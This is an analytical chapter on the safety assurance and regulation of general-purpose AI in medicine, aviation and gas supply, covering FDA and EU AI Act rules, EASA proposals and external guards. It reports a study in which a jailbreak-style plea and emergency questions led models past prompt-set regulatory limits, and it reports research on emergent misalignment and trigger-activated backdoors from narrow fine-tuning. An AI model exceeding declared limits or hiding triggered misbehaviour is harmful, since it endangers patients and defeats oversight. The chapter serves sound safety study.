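Khlaaf (2023) proposed assessing each intended use of a general model separately, within its own operational domain, because assessing the model's risks over all conceivable tasks is not feasible. There are too many applications, each with its own risks, and insisting on solving that problem first would be unproductive. Even a fault that occurs in every application can have different consequences in each. For example, a model that confuses two similar names might cause an awkward email in an office, but the same mistake in a pharmacy might poison a patient.

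A car's operational domain lists roads, weather and speeds. Khlaaf replaces these with five categories:

- Application: the field of use, with 17 examples such as human health, law and finance.
- Users and agents: the people who use the system, label its data or supervise it, and those it makes judgements about.
- Vector: the part of the system through which harm could arise, such as the training data, the model or the interface.
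- Protected characteristics: for example age, disability, race and language.
- Assets: what the organisation could lose, such as data, money or equipment.

Assessors work through the combinations and record each hazard they find. Khlaaf's example is a skin cancer classifier that misses cancers on darker skin because its training data represented those patients poorly. The entry lists health as the application, training data as the vector and race as the protected characteristic. Its rating is 2B (critical severity and probable occurrence) on a scale from 1A, the worst, to 4E. The developers then add protections and rate the hazard again, repeating this until no undesirable risk remains.

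The categories lead to useful questions about the drug-interaction lookup. Under the age category, an assessor might note that older patients often take several medicines. If a query lists five medicines, the tool must check ten pairs. Under language, the assessor might ask about brand names that differ between countries. The frequency ratings are harder to justify, because Khlaaf leaves the method of estimating likelihood to future research.

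### What a declared use leaves unchanged

McDermid and colleagues describe an electric motor that engineers had to analyse without knowing which wheels it would drive. The example supports Khlaaf's insistence on context. A model provider has the same problem, with far more possible arrangements.

Once a carmaker mounts the motor on the rear axle, the motor can no longer drive a front wheel, so engineers can ignore the other arrangements. A model, however, keeps all its other abilities when a hospital declares it a drug-interaction lookup. The declaration narrows what the hospital has to assess, but the hospital still needs some way to keep the model within that use.

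### An instruction to stay within the rules

The simplest way to restrict a general model to one medical use is to tell it what its job is. Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter (2025), in *Unregulated large language models produce medical device-like output*, tested whether language models could be induced to exceed a regulatory limit. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had not authorised any such model to support clinical decisions, although some decision support does not count as a medical device and needs no authorisation.

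The researchers used the May 2024 versions of GPT-4 and Llama 3. They told each model that it was a support tool in a doctor's practice, not a medical device. To keep its non-device status, it had to support health professionals without replacing or directing their judgement. The prompt warned that giving a specific diagnosis or treatment instruction would break the rules, especially in an emergency.

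Each conversation then contained three requests. The first concerned preventive care, and the second an emergency: cardiac arrest, sepsis, anaphylaxis (a severe allergic reaction), stroke or an opioid overdose. In the third, the user, as an intern who did not know what to do, pleaded for help. The researchers ran each of the five scenarios five times per model, giving 25 responses from each model to each request. The table shows how many broke the rules, based on the percentages in their preprint, *Large language model non-compliance with FDA guidance for clinical decision support devices* (2024).

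| Request | GPT-4 | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Preventive care | 0 of 25 | 0 of 25 in the final text |
| Emergency | 25 of 25 (100%) | 13 of 25 (52%) |
| Plea from an intern | 20 of 25 (80%) | 9 of 25 (36%) |

The researchers had designed the plea as a jailbreak, a request meant to get around a model's restrictions, but an ordinary question about an emergency produced more violations than the plea did.

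In four of the preventive care conversations, Llama 3 displayed advice that broke the rules, and then something, probably a separate filter, replaced it with an apology. The table counts those responses as compliant, but a user could have read the advice before it disappeared.

Weissman and colleagues judged all the advice clinically appropriate. But their preprint reports that Llama 3 also recommended aspirin for anaphylaxis and opioid overdose, which aspirin does not treat, and for stroke, where it could be dangerous if the cause is bleeding.

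Some of the advice that broke the rules was what any bystander should do, such as calling an ambulance or giving naloxone for an overdose. A model that followed the instruction perfectly might have left a patient worse off. A restricted product therefore needs a safe response to questions outside its scope. For an emergency, its developers could write a fixed message that tells the user whom to call.

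No one appears to have published a repeat of this experiment with 2026 models. Newer models follow some limits more reliably. In Anthropic's sandbox tests, for example, clearly describing the boundary cut attempts to cross it to about 2% or less. But those tests involved routine computer tasks, where stopping harmed nobody. In a medical emergency, the instruction conflicts with the model's training to help, so the improvement may not carry over.

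### Intended use in American law

The FDA decides whether a product is a medical device largely from its intended use, the purpose for which the manufacturer offers it, and then authorises the device for a specific medical purpose. Under the 2022 guidance that Weissman and colleagues used, software for health professionals could avoid device status if it gave general recommendations instead of specific directives and showed the basis for them, so that the professional could decide independently. Software for clinical emergencies counted as a device, as did any decision support for patients or their carers.

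A drug-interaction lookup for pharmacists that displays its source would probably not count as a device under these criteria. The same lookup would count as one if the hospital offered it to patients, even with an identical model and database. The difference is reasonable because a pharmacist can recognise many wrong answers that a patient would believe.

People may use a product for purposes other than the one its manufacturer states. *Evidence Synthesis of the Ethical and Legal Challenges of Generative Artificial Intelligence* points out that general-purpose models carry disclaimers against using them for clinical decisions, while the public increasingly uses them for health decisions. Martin and Peile, in *AI in Medicine*, argue that ChatGPT Health is an unregulated medical device because its intended use includes diagnosing symptoms and referring people for care. *If a therapy bot walks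 like a duck* (2025) argues for regulating language models as devices when they provide therapy-like functions.

These arguments depend on whether a product's behaviour can reveal an intended use that its maker denies. A conventional device's behaviour rarely differs much from its stated use, since a device such as a syringe pump can do little else. According to MedTech Dive, the limits of a generative AI device's intended use are harder to know because it may accept open-ended inputs and perform several tasks.

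The FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee discussed generative AI devices in November 2024 and again in November 2025, when it focused on mental health. Mondaq's *FDA seeks guidance from the Digital Health Advisory Committee* reports that experts at the second meeting wanted the FDA to distinguish products sold directly to consumers from prescription devices under clinical oversight. They also wanted a clearer line between medical devices and general wellness products. William Agnew, who studies AI ethics at Carnegie Mellon University, told the meeting that some commercial chatbots falsely claim to be therapists.

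### What the FDA proposed in August 2026

The FDA followed these meetings with a discussion paper on 18 August 2026. The FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* states that the paper is neither draft nor final guidance and does not set out what evidence manufacturers will need. RAPS's *GenAI* reports more than 500 public comments. In November, Reuter's *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (2026) reported that the agency still planned to develop a policy. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) suggests that a formal policy could take months or years.

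The paper rates risk on two scales. The first covers what the software does, from giving information to acting without supervision, and the second covers the consequences of relying on a wrong output. The drug-interaction lookup would be near the bottom of the first scale and, for some combinations of medicines, near the top of the second. Covington notes that the FDA does not say how much evidence each position on the scales would require.

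The FDA suggests modelling evaluation on the training and licensing of doctors. Developers would first test a device on benchmarks and then confirm its performance in more realistic conditions. One option is shadow deployment, in which the device processes real cases but its answers do not affect care. This would help with premise 7 (test evidence that represents service) because the cases would come from clinical work.

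The comparison with doctors is limited because examiners have long experience of how doctors' exam results relate to their work, but much less experience with language models. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, points out that the standard for passing a test should come from the device's design requirements, but the FDA does not discuss how to write them for a device with varied outputs. This is the problem of premise 1 (a defined function), and Lenz suggests that the FDA should have dealt with it before discussing how to assess risks and devices.

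The FDA also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale if the manufacturer monitored the device closely afterwards. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* supports the idea, which its author had already proposed to the advisory committee. The manufacturer might repeat the benchmarks regularly and have clinicians review a sample of answers. Lenz observes that the FDA has suggested similar trade-offs before but has been reluctant to make them. Monitoring also finds some errors only after they have reached patients, so it is better suited to a tool whose individual mistakes do little harm than to one that can kill a patient with a single wrong answer.

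Manufacturers would have to evaluate the finished device, even if another company supplied the model. To help them, the model's provider could voluntarily give the FDA a confidential file describing, for example, the model's architecture, the origin of its training data and the provider's commitments on updates. Manufacturers could then refer to the file with the provider's permission. This would resemble the analysis of a car part out of context, because the regulator would get information that a carmaker using a closed model currently lacks. But Applied Clinical Trials (2026) reports that the file would not authorise the model for use in any device, so each manufacturer would still have to show that its own device was safe and effective.

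### UpDoc and the insulin calculator

By late 2026, the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component. A US health department spokesperson quoted by MedTech Dive said that none of them used generative AI. Yet on 25 June 2026, the company UpDoc had announced FDA clearance for what it called the first medical software with language models that talk to patients, according to McGuireWoods' *A pathway for clinical AI developers opens* (2026).

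The FDA's public records show that it cleared UpDoc's software in December 2025 to help adults with type 2 diabetes manage their insulin. Innolitics' *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* (2026) explains that the records do not identify a language model and that the June announcement might have been about a different device. The health department may also not consider a device generative if conventional software performs the regulated function. The public evidence does not settle the disagreement.

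The FDA's decision summary for UpDoc describes a conversation service, which talks to the patient, and a separate clinical service. A health professional sets each patient's treatment plan, including the dosing rules and glucose targets, and the software calculates insulin instructions from that plan. The FDA therefore classified the product as a drug-dose calculator and compared it with an older insulin calculator. If a language model handles the conversation, the main danger is that it records the wrong blood glucose reading, since fixed rules calculate the dose.

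The FDA also approved a plan for future changes. Under the clearance letter, UpDoc can make changes within that plan without a new application, but a major change to the intended use would need one. Innolitics reports that the changes must preserve the fixed dosing logic. The plan therefore partly restores premise 4 (a fixed configuration whose changes the integrator controls) for the part that calculates insulin. It would help less if a provider changed a model that handles the conversation.

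UpDoc's application included no clinical tests of the device, which is not unusual. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?* cites a review of 903 AI devices in which 24% had no clinical performance study. Without patients, engineers can check much of the logic of a calculator with fixed rules, but they would find it harder to predict how people will describe their symptoms and readings to a conversational system.

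Other products have reached patients by different routes. Dexcom added a generative feature to its glucose sensors to give wellness recommendations, and said the feature did not require an application. Limbic, which offers cognitive behavioural therapy through phone calls with an AI agent, is in an FDA pilot that exempts companies from advance authorisation while they collect data.

### Five ways to restrict the drug-interaction lookup

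The hospital could enforce the scope of its lookup in several ways, alone or in combination. The table shows which premises each would help restore.

| Method | Premises it helps restore | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Written instruction | None reliably | The model can ignore it and produce any text |
| Input filter | 2 (bounded inputs), in part | A permitted question can lead to an answer outside the scope |
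| Approved documents | 3 (traceability), for facts; 5 (no hostile environment), in part | The model can misread a document or add to it |
| Fixed menu of outputs | 1 (a defined function) and 6 (limited authority); it also makes 7 (representative tests) easier | The model can choose the wrong item |
| Fine-tuning | None by itself | Training can change behaviour outside the scope |

An input filter is usually a smaller model or a set of rules that sorts questions before the main model receives them. Suppose pharmacists ask 1,000 questions a day, and 50 are out of scope. A filter that blocks 95% of those and wrongly blocks 2% of the others would let through two or three out-of-scope questions a day and reject 19 legitimate ones. A stricter filter would frustrate more pharmacists, who might turn to an unrestricted chatbot instead.

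Filtering by topic would not have solved the problem that Weissman and colleagues found, because the emergencies in their study were medical questions. A filter on questions also cannot prevent the model from adding advice that the user didn't ask for. In the lookup, a pharmacist might ask a permitted question about clarithromycin and simvastatin, and the model might add that the patient should switch to another drug at a particular dose.

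Developers who want to limit a model's answers to approved documents usually use retrieval-augmented generation. The software searches a chosen collection for relevant passages and adds them to the prompt, and the model writes its answer from them. Prof. Valmed, a decision support tool certified in Europe in 2025, uses this method to combine ChatGPT with a curated collection of guidelines and medical literature.

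This gives each answer a source that the pharmacist can check. It also makes the environment less hostile, because strangers cannot add text to the collection as they could to a Gemini user's calendar. But the model still writes the answer, and *How to bring generative AI to oncology practice* warns that models invent facts even with retrieval. The model might, for instance, attribute one antibiotic's interactions to another.

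If the collection has no passage on a pair of drugs, the model might also report that no interaction exists. The software should instead respond that it has no information, without using the model to generate text.

Limiting the model to a fixed menu of outputs gives the tightest control. The hospital could have it choose one of five, such as "contraindicated", "serious", "minor", "none recorded" and "ask a specialist", with software rejecting anything else. The tool could then no longer recommend morphine, and testers could compare each output with the right answer, as SMIRK's testers could for pedestrian detection. However, the model could still choose wrongly, and "none recorded" would be a dangerous answer for clarithromycin and simvastatin. Talk2Drive's models also chose from a short list of scripts, and sometimes chose badly.

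The hospital can reduce this risk by not using the model to make the medical decision. If pharmacists selected both medicines from a list of 1,000, the hospital would not need a language model, because an ordinary database could store the answer for each of the 499,500 possible pairs. The model becomes useful when pharmacists type or speak naturally and may use brand names or misspell words. It can then identify the two medicines, and the database can supply the answer.

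In this design, the model might confuse Celebrex, a painkiller, with Celexa, an antidepressant. The software should therefore display the names of both medicines the model picked and ask the pharmacist to confirm them. If the model picks the wrong pair once in 1,000 questions, and pharmacists notice nine out of ten of these errors, the hospital would get an answer about the wrong medicines roughly once every ten days instead of once a day. Some of those answers could cause harm, though many would not.

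The hospital could measure the error rate in shadow deployment. By the 3/p rule, about 30,000 questions with no unnoticed errors would support a claim that such errors occur on fewer than 1 in 10,000 questions. At 1,000 questions a day, that would take a month. The results would represent this hospital's questions well, though perhaps not those of a children's hospital.

None of these methods prevents the model from changing. *How to bring generative AI to oncology practice* recommends that hospitals manage model updates much as they manage their lists of approved drugs, with regression tests and a recorded approval for every new version. For the lookup, the hospital would need another month of shadow deployment before it could repeat its claim for a new version.

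### Fine-tuning and emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on examples of the desired task. The hospital could use several thousand questions about drug interactions, with correct answers. The model would probably become more accurate and follow the required format more often. But it would keep most of its other abilities, much as Kimi K3.1 Pro kept most of its hacking skill after Moonshot removed security material from its training.

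Narrow training can also have broad effects. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code presented to the user without a warning. About 20% of the fine-tuned model's answers to a selected set of unrelated questions were misaligned (hostile or harmful), while the original GPT-4o gave no such answers. The researchers called this emergent misalignment.

The effect disappeared when the researchers changed the examples so that the user asked for insecure code for a computer security class, so the flawed code alone was not enough to cause it. This suggests that the model learned from the apparent purpose of the code as well as from the code itself.

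They also trained a version that became misaligned only when the prompt contained a particular trigger. Testers who didn't know the trigger would have found little wrong with it, just as a long test of Ladkin and Littlewood's software might never activate its hidden maintenance mode.

Turner, Soligo and colleagues later fine-tuned small open models on bad medical advice and found that up to 40% of their responses to general questions were misaligned. The models still wrote coherently, so a tester could not dismiss the misaligned answers as the output of a broken model. But researchers at OpenAI found that further training on a few hundred good examples could largely reverse the effect.

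The researchers deliberately filled the training data in these experiments with harmful answers. The results do not show that a hospital would cause emergent misalignment by training a model on correct drug information, or on data with a few mistakes. A more realistic danger is a large set of outdated answers that nobody has checked. Even with good data, the hospital would have to look for changes outside the subject of the training, because harmless examples can also weaken a model's safeguards.

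Fine-tuning is therefore an awkward way to restrict a model. The hospital wants to test only drug interactions, but fine-tuning gives it a reason to test everything else too. The hospital can reduce this burden by having the software accept only two names from the list of medicines as the model's output. A hostile answer then cannot reach the pharmacist, and the hospital can concentrate its tests on whether the names are right.

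## European rules built on a declared purpose

The hospital decides for itself what its lookup tool is for, and in Europe such a decision also has legal consequences. Under the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), the strictest duties depend on the purpose a company declares for an AI system, much as the FDA classifies medical products by intended use. A general-purpose model has no single purpose to declare, so lawmakers added separate rules for such models during the negotiations.

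### How general-purpose models entered the law

The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed the AI Act in April 2021. The proposal followed the approach of European product safety law, in which a manufacturer states what a product is for and deals with the risks of that use. It banned a few practices and listed "high-risk" uses, such as screening job applications. Providers of high-risk systems would have to manage risks, check their data, keep records, arrange human oversight, and make the systems accurate and secure. Most other AI systems would have few duties or none.

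The proposal had no rules for general-purpose models. In late 2021, negotiators for the member states suggested that the Act should not cover a general-purpose system merely because somebody could use it for something risky. By December 2022, days after the release of ChatGPT, the member states instead wanted such systems to meet some of the high-risk requirements unless the provider had excluded every high-risk use. In June 2023, the European Parliament proposed separate duties for the models themselves.

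France, Germany and Italy resisted binding rules on models in November 2023. They argued that the risks come from applications, so the law should regulate those and leave model developers to codes of conduct. This is close to Khlaaf's case for assessing each use separately. But integrators cannot inspect or repair a closed model, so rules for applications alone would give integrators duties that only the model's provider could fulfil. The final Act has a chapter on general-purpose models. *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024*, a scholarly introduction to the law, connects this chapter with the rapid spread of generative AI.

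### Models and systems

The Act defines a system's intended purpose as the use its provider intends, including the specific context and conditions. The provider's instructions, advertising, public statements and technical documents help establish it. The Act defines a general-purpose model by its capabilities, without reference to an intended purpose. Such a model shows "significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can become part of many different systems.

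The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give a rough test for whether a model is general-purpose. It probably is if its training took more than 10^23 arithmetic operations and it can either generate language or turn text into images or video. A model that only transcribes speech does not count, even above that threshold, because its task is too narrow.

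The Act also distinguishes a model from a system. GPT-5.2 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system because it adds an interface and other software. The high-risk rules apply to systems, and the newer chapter applies to models. A company that sells a system containing its own model has both sets of duties. McDermid and colleagues make a similar distinction between downstream and upstream safety.

### A threshold of 10^25 operations

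The Act places extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm from the kinds of abilities found in the most advanced models. It presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. Training a language model takes about six operations per parameter for each token. A model with 200 billion parameters and 10 trillion training tokens therefore needs about 6 × (2 × 10^11) × 10^13, or 1.2 × 10^25, operations, which is just above the threshold. Training the same model on 8 trillion tokens would put it just below.

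The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks and can argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also add smaller models to the group, for instance based on their benchmark results or number of business users. Providers of models in the group must test them, including with simulated attacks. They must also assess and reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft.

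The number of operations is a convenient criterion because a developer can estimate it before training, when nobody knows what the model will be able to do. But it is a poor guide to any particular ability. Moonshot more than doubled Kimi K3's score on a hacking test through further training, and the operation count would have been the same if the company had used that training to teach the model French grammar instead.

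### What integrators receive

Anyone who builds a system on a general-purpose model depends on its provider for information. The Act therefore requires providers to give integrators documentation that helps them understand the model's abilities and limits and meet their own legal duties. At a minimum, it must cover:

- the tasks the provider intends for the model, the kinds of system it suits and the acceptable-use policy
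- the architecture, the number of parameters and the licence
- the form and maximum size of inputs and outputs
- how the model interacts with other software and hardware, and what an integrator needs in order to connect it
- the type and origin of the training data, and how the provider selected them

The gas company that uses a model to advise people who report a smell of gas would find some of this list useful, such as how long a message the model can accept. But the list does not include failure rates, and the provider could not supply the one the company needs, because it has not tested the model on reports of gas leaks. The provider gives a fuller record of the model's training and evaluation to the authorities if they ask for it, but not to integrators.

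The high-risk rules also require suitable training data. An integrator can check the data it uses for fine-tuning and testing, but it has only the provider's description of the original training data. Providers of free open-source models do not have to supply the documentation unless the model has systemic risk.

Model providers must keep the documentation up to date, but the Act does not give integrators a fixed notice period before a model changes. Under the high-risk rules, a system's provider must assess it again if it changes in a way the provider had not planned for and the change affects compliance. The gas company might have to repeat its assessment because another company updated the model.

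### When a user becomes a provider

If the gas company builds its assistant on a model it accesses through an API, it is the provider of that assistant from the start. The assistant would probably be a high-risk system, because the Act's list includes safety components in the supply of gas. For that category, the company would normally carry out the required assessment itself, without an outside inspector.

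Article 25 covers companies that start from a finished system. If the gas company instead subscribed to an ordinary office chatbot and used it to decide which gas leaks were urgent, it would take on the provider's duties for that use, because it would have changed the chatbot's intended purpose to a high-risk one. A company also takes on those duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system or substantially modifies one.

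This rule makes sense because the gas company, unlike the chatbot's maker, knows its customers and the hazards of a leak. The maker must normally help the new provider with information and technical access, unless it has clearly stated that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. In that case, the gas company would have the provider's duties but no legal right to the maker's help.

Makers of general-purpose systems therefore have an incentive to forbid high-risk uses on paper. Bertuzzi reported in *How AI's 'intended purpose' could define companies' EU regulatory burden* (2025) that some were already doing so in their acceptable-use policies. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) would make such exclusions less effective. If a provider presents a system as broadly useful and does not consistently exclude high-risk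 uses, the Commission would treat those uses as part of the system's intended purpose. An exclusion in the terms of service would not help a provider whose advertising promoted the same use.

Smith (2026) states the consequence in the title of *A general intended purpose includes all high risk use cases by default*. A provider of a general chatbot would have to satisfy the high-risk rules for uses as different as recruitment and gas supply, or exclude those uses throughout its materials. Satisfying the rules for every high-risk use would require the open-ended assessment that Khlaaf thought infeasible, so most providers will presumably choose exclusion. Under the draft's wording, a consistent exclusion could be enough to avoid the high-risk rules even if the chatbot still ranks job applicants for any user who asks.

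Integrators object that they may take on these duties by accident. CEE Legal Matters' *How AI's intended purpose could define companies' EU regulatory burden* gives the example of Microsoft forbidding the use of its Copilot assistant to filter job applications. If an employee uses it to screen CVs anyway, the employer may become the provider of a high-risk system without realising it. A lawyer at William Fry calls the provisions a potential "massive time bomb". The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25, which may clarify how far an employer is responsible for such use.

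The threshold for changing a model is much higher than the one for changing a system's purpose. Under the 2025 guidelines, a company that trains a general-purpose model further becomes the provider of a new one only if it uses more than a third of the original training operations. For the model in the earlier calculation, that is 4 × 10^24 operations. If the hospital fine-tuned it on 2 million tokens of questions about drug interactions, it would use about 2.4 × 10^18, less than a millionth of the threshold. Yet Betley and colleagues changed GPT-4o's behaviour on unrelated subjects by fine-tuning it on only 6,000 examples. The threshold spares small companies a lot of paperwork, but it does not separate harmless changes from dangerous ones.

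Another part of the draft stops companies from avoiding the high-risk rules by dividing a system into small modules. Enzai, a company that sells AI governance software, quotes a passage that treats several connected AI agents as one system if they together serve a high-risk purpose. The guidelines will not bind the courts. EU AI Regulation Decoded's *Draft high-risk guidelines* (2026) reports that the Commission planned to adopt the final version by the end of 2026.

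### The rules in December 2026

Most of the duties that depend on intended purpose do not apply yet. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a set of amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed them. The table shows the main dates.

| Rules | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| First banned practices | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged |
| Duties of general-purpose model providers | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
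| Commission's power to enforce those duties | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Marking of AI-generated content | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 at the latest |
| High-risk systems used on their own, such as recruitment software | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in products that other safety laws cover | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Lawmakers explained in the amendments that both the technical standards and the national bodies that would supervise and assess high-risk systems were late. Without the standards, companies would have had to work out for themselves what counts as adequate accuracy, for example. Because of the delay, the chapter lawmakers added last now applies, but the core of the 2021 proposal does not yet. Models on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to the European Commission (2025).

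Providers can use a voluntary Code of Practice to show that they meet the model duties. Independent experts drafted it, and the Commission published the final version in July 2025. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, and the last applies only to models with systemic risk. Under the transparency chapter, a signatory should normally answer an integrator's request for further information within 14 days. The safety and security chapter commits signatories to a report on each model and to written risk frameworks much like those some companies already had.

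OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole Code, and xAI signed only the safety chapter. Google warned that the rules could slow European development and expose trade secrets. Meta refused to sign, saying that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. A company that does not sign still has the same legal duties but must show in some other way that it meets them.

The Commission can now demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also require a provider to restrict a model or withdraw it from the market. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the amendments gave the Commission's AI Office a larger role in enforcement. The Commission can use these powers to remove a dangerous model from Europe, as Waymo's regulator removed the company's cars from freeways,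 but this depends on someone identifying the danger first.

### A ban that depends on outputs

The 2026 amendments rely on declared purpose even more than the original Act in one respect. They narrow the term "safety component", which determines whether AI inside a product is high-risk. A component has a safety function only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. Lawmakers wanted to spare features that only assist users or improve efficiency from strict rules. The definition still includes any component whose failure would endanger people or property, so a company could not avoid the rules just by describing its gas-leak assistant as customer service.

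One ban in the amendments does not depend only on a system's declared purpose. It covers AI systems intended to produce child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. It also covers systems intended for something else if they can foreseeably and repeatedly produce such material and the provider has not taken reasonable and adequate measures to prevent it. The amendments mention refusal training, output filters and monitoring for abuse as possible measures. A provider of a general image generator therefore cannot comply simply by forbidding such material in its terms of use.

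This ban is closer to a safety requirement than the rest of the Act, because a tester can try to produce the banned images and count the successes. But lawmakers state that it should not stop providers from developing the underlying ability, and it requires only that they take reasonable measures to control the output. Lawmakers could write such a rule because they could describe the output they wanted to prevent. Most of the Act regulates processes and documents instead, because they could not describe every harmful thing a general-purpose model might produce.

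For high-risk systems, those processes will be useful to a safety engineer. The gas company will have to write down what its assistant is for, test it for that use, keep logs and give a person the means to intervene. The Act also requires protection against deliberate attacks, so the company cannot leave security out of its argument, as the SMIRK team did. But the company could produce the same documents for an assistant that can send only one of five fixed messages as for one that can write anything, and the Act makes the company responsible for choosing between the two.

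### Aviation starts with narrower systems

Aircraft have their own safety laws, but Article 108 of the AI Act requires the EU to take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account when it writes new aviation rules on AI. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) responded with a proposal, NPA 2025-07, in November 2025.

EASA (2026) describes AI assurance as evidence that a system performs its intended function safely and reliably within its declared operational domain. It suggests that authorities ask an applicant what task the system supports, which decisions it may influence, where its domain ends and what it should not be used for. A company seeking approval for a runway-obstacle detector could answer all four questions, but the provider of a general-purpose model could not answer any of them until someone had chosen an application.

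The proposal covers systems that assist people or work with them under human oversight. According to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, it applies to supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples as SMIRK's detector did, and unsupervised learning, in which a model looks for patterns in unlabelled data. EASA left generative AI, reinforcement learning and several other methods for later. The proposal also excludes systems whose failure could be catastrophic, according to 120magl's *How EASA is Building Trustworthy AI for Safer Skies*.

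EASA chose these limits deliberately. It says in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* that it wants innovation to develop within "clearly defined and manageable safety boundaries". It would not allow a safety-related system to keep learning in service. Developers would have to train a new version separately and introduce it through a controlled, documented process, which preserves premise 4 (a fixed configuration). A closed model that its provider updates at will could not meet that condition.

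The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, wants stricter limits. It considers systems unsuitable for safety-critical work if nobody can follow their processing, and it opposes rules that could give AI even limited operational authority. It also worries that a system may produce a made-up answer at the edge of its domain without warning the crew. By September 2026, EASA had not yet published its responses to the public comments. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported that a second proposal would apply the framework to particular areas of aviation.

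### Language models in EASA's concept paper

EASA uses a series of non-binding concept papers to explore methods it is not ready to regulate. It published Proposed Issue 03 on 3 June 2026. EASA (2026) announced that this issue adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI (which reasons from explicit rules and facts) and advanced automation that may operate with no person present. The announcement does not mention large language models.

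The paper explicitly includes generative language models in its scope, according to mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post about the paper's foreword and introduction. By that account, the paper covers "narrow" AI, built for specific jobs in defined contexts. Artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical machine that could do anything, "falls outside the boundaries of what can presently be certified". The paper would allow off-the-shelf models such as language models only under strict limits on how critical their function is, and after a careful evaluation of their performance.

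A current general-purpose model fits neither description well, because it was not built for a specific job and cannot do everything. The likely solution is to approve a system that uses such a model for one job. Lufthansa, for example, has investigated a troubleshooting assistant that uses a language model. EASA's paper on its general approach suggests that an approved organisation may not need to qualify a tool if someone fully and independently verifies its outputs. A troubleshooting assistant could meet that condition if the mechanic checks every suggestion against the approved manual. If mechanics relied on the suggestions without checking them, the airline would need evidence about the assistant itself.

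As mefby explains, EASA uses the declared operational domain as a "proxy" for the traceability that learned systems lack. An applicant shows that the system was operating in conditions covered by the evidence, instead of showing which requirement led to an output.

For a camera that looks for obstacles on a runway, the applicant can list those conditions as ranges of light, weather and distance, and collect images across them. The domain of a troubleshooting assistant might be one type of aircraft and its maintenance manual, but that leaves open what a mechanic might type. Even if a question is about the right aircraft and component, the model could invent a torque setting for a bolt. Checking that the question falls within the declared domain would not reveal that error. The airline would need to know how often the model invents such figures, or have another part of the system check each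 one against the manual before the mechanic sees it.

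## Checks placed outside the model

When an airline checks every torque setting from a model against the approved manual before the mechanic sees it, that check is a guard outside the model. Bloomfield and Rushby argue that safety should rest mainly on guards of this kind. They see no feasible way to show that a large learned model has few faults, so they assume it will sometimes fail and look for another part of the system to prevent the harm. How well a guard works depends largely on where it gets its information.

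### Guardrails that share the model's faults

Developers call many protections "guardrails", including safety training, written instructions and prompts that tell a model to review its own answer. Suppose a mechanic asks for the torque setting of one bolt, and the model gives the setting for a similar bolt nearby. If the software then prompts the same model to check the answer, the model may confuse the two bolts again and approve the wrong setting.

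Bloomfield and Rushby explain the problem in terms of a "local model", a system's representation of its immediate surroundings. In a self-driving car, this includes the road layout and the positions of nearby vehicles and pedestrians. A guardrail inside a language model relies on the same local model as the answer it checks, so a mistake there affects both. They accept that internal guardrails can help but conclude that nobody can assure the benefit.

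Bloomfield and Rushby also doubt that a fall in minor failures implies a similar fall in serious ones. In an example they take from the safety researcher Koopman, one system has 100 serious faults, each appearing once in 100 million uses. A second has 100,000 serious faults, each appearing once in 100 billion uses. Both systems fail about once in a million uses. After a billion uses, developers will have seen almost all of the first system's faults but only about 1% of the second's. Repairing every fault they had seen would leave the second system almost as dangerous as before. Bloomfield and Rushby expect general-purpose models to resemble the second system.

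An external guard avoids the model's mistakes only if it has its own reliable information about the situation. For example, a learned system can fly an unmanned aircraft that must stay within a fixed block of airspace while a conventional navigation unit tracks its position. If the aircraft crosses the boundary, a conventional guidance system takes over. Engineers can assure the navigation unit and the guidance system by ordinary methods.

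A guard that checks a car's planned path gives weaker protection if it relies on the car's neural network to detect objects. When the network misses a pedestrian, the guard can calculate everything correctly and still approve a path that would hit that person.

### Two layers and a common cause

*New white paper* (University of York, 2024) considers whether the idea of a guardrail is too simple, and looks to safety engineering for more specific ways to control the risks of general-purpose AI. Safety engineers often think in terms of layers of protection. For each layer, they ask which hazard it addresses, how often it fails when needed, and whether another layer could fail for the same reason.

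Whether a guard fails independently of the model matters most when engineers combine their failure rates. Suppose a model makes a dangerous error once in 100 demands, and a guard misses dangerous errors once in 100 demands. If the failures are independent, both happen on the same demand with probability 0.01 × 0.01, or once in 10,000 demands.

Now suppose that a tenth of each layer's failures have a common cause that defeats both layers. The common cause occurs with probability 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001. Each layer's remaining failures have probability 0.009, so they coincide with probability 0.009² = 0.000081. The total is 0.001081, or about 1.1 failures in 1,000 demands, almost eleven times the rate for independent layers.

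A third layer of the same quality would barely help if the common cause defeated it too. The combined failure probability would drop only from 0.00108 to about 0.00100, whereas three independent layers would fail together once in a million demands. An engineer should instead spend the money on finding a guard that works differently.

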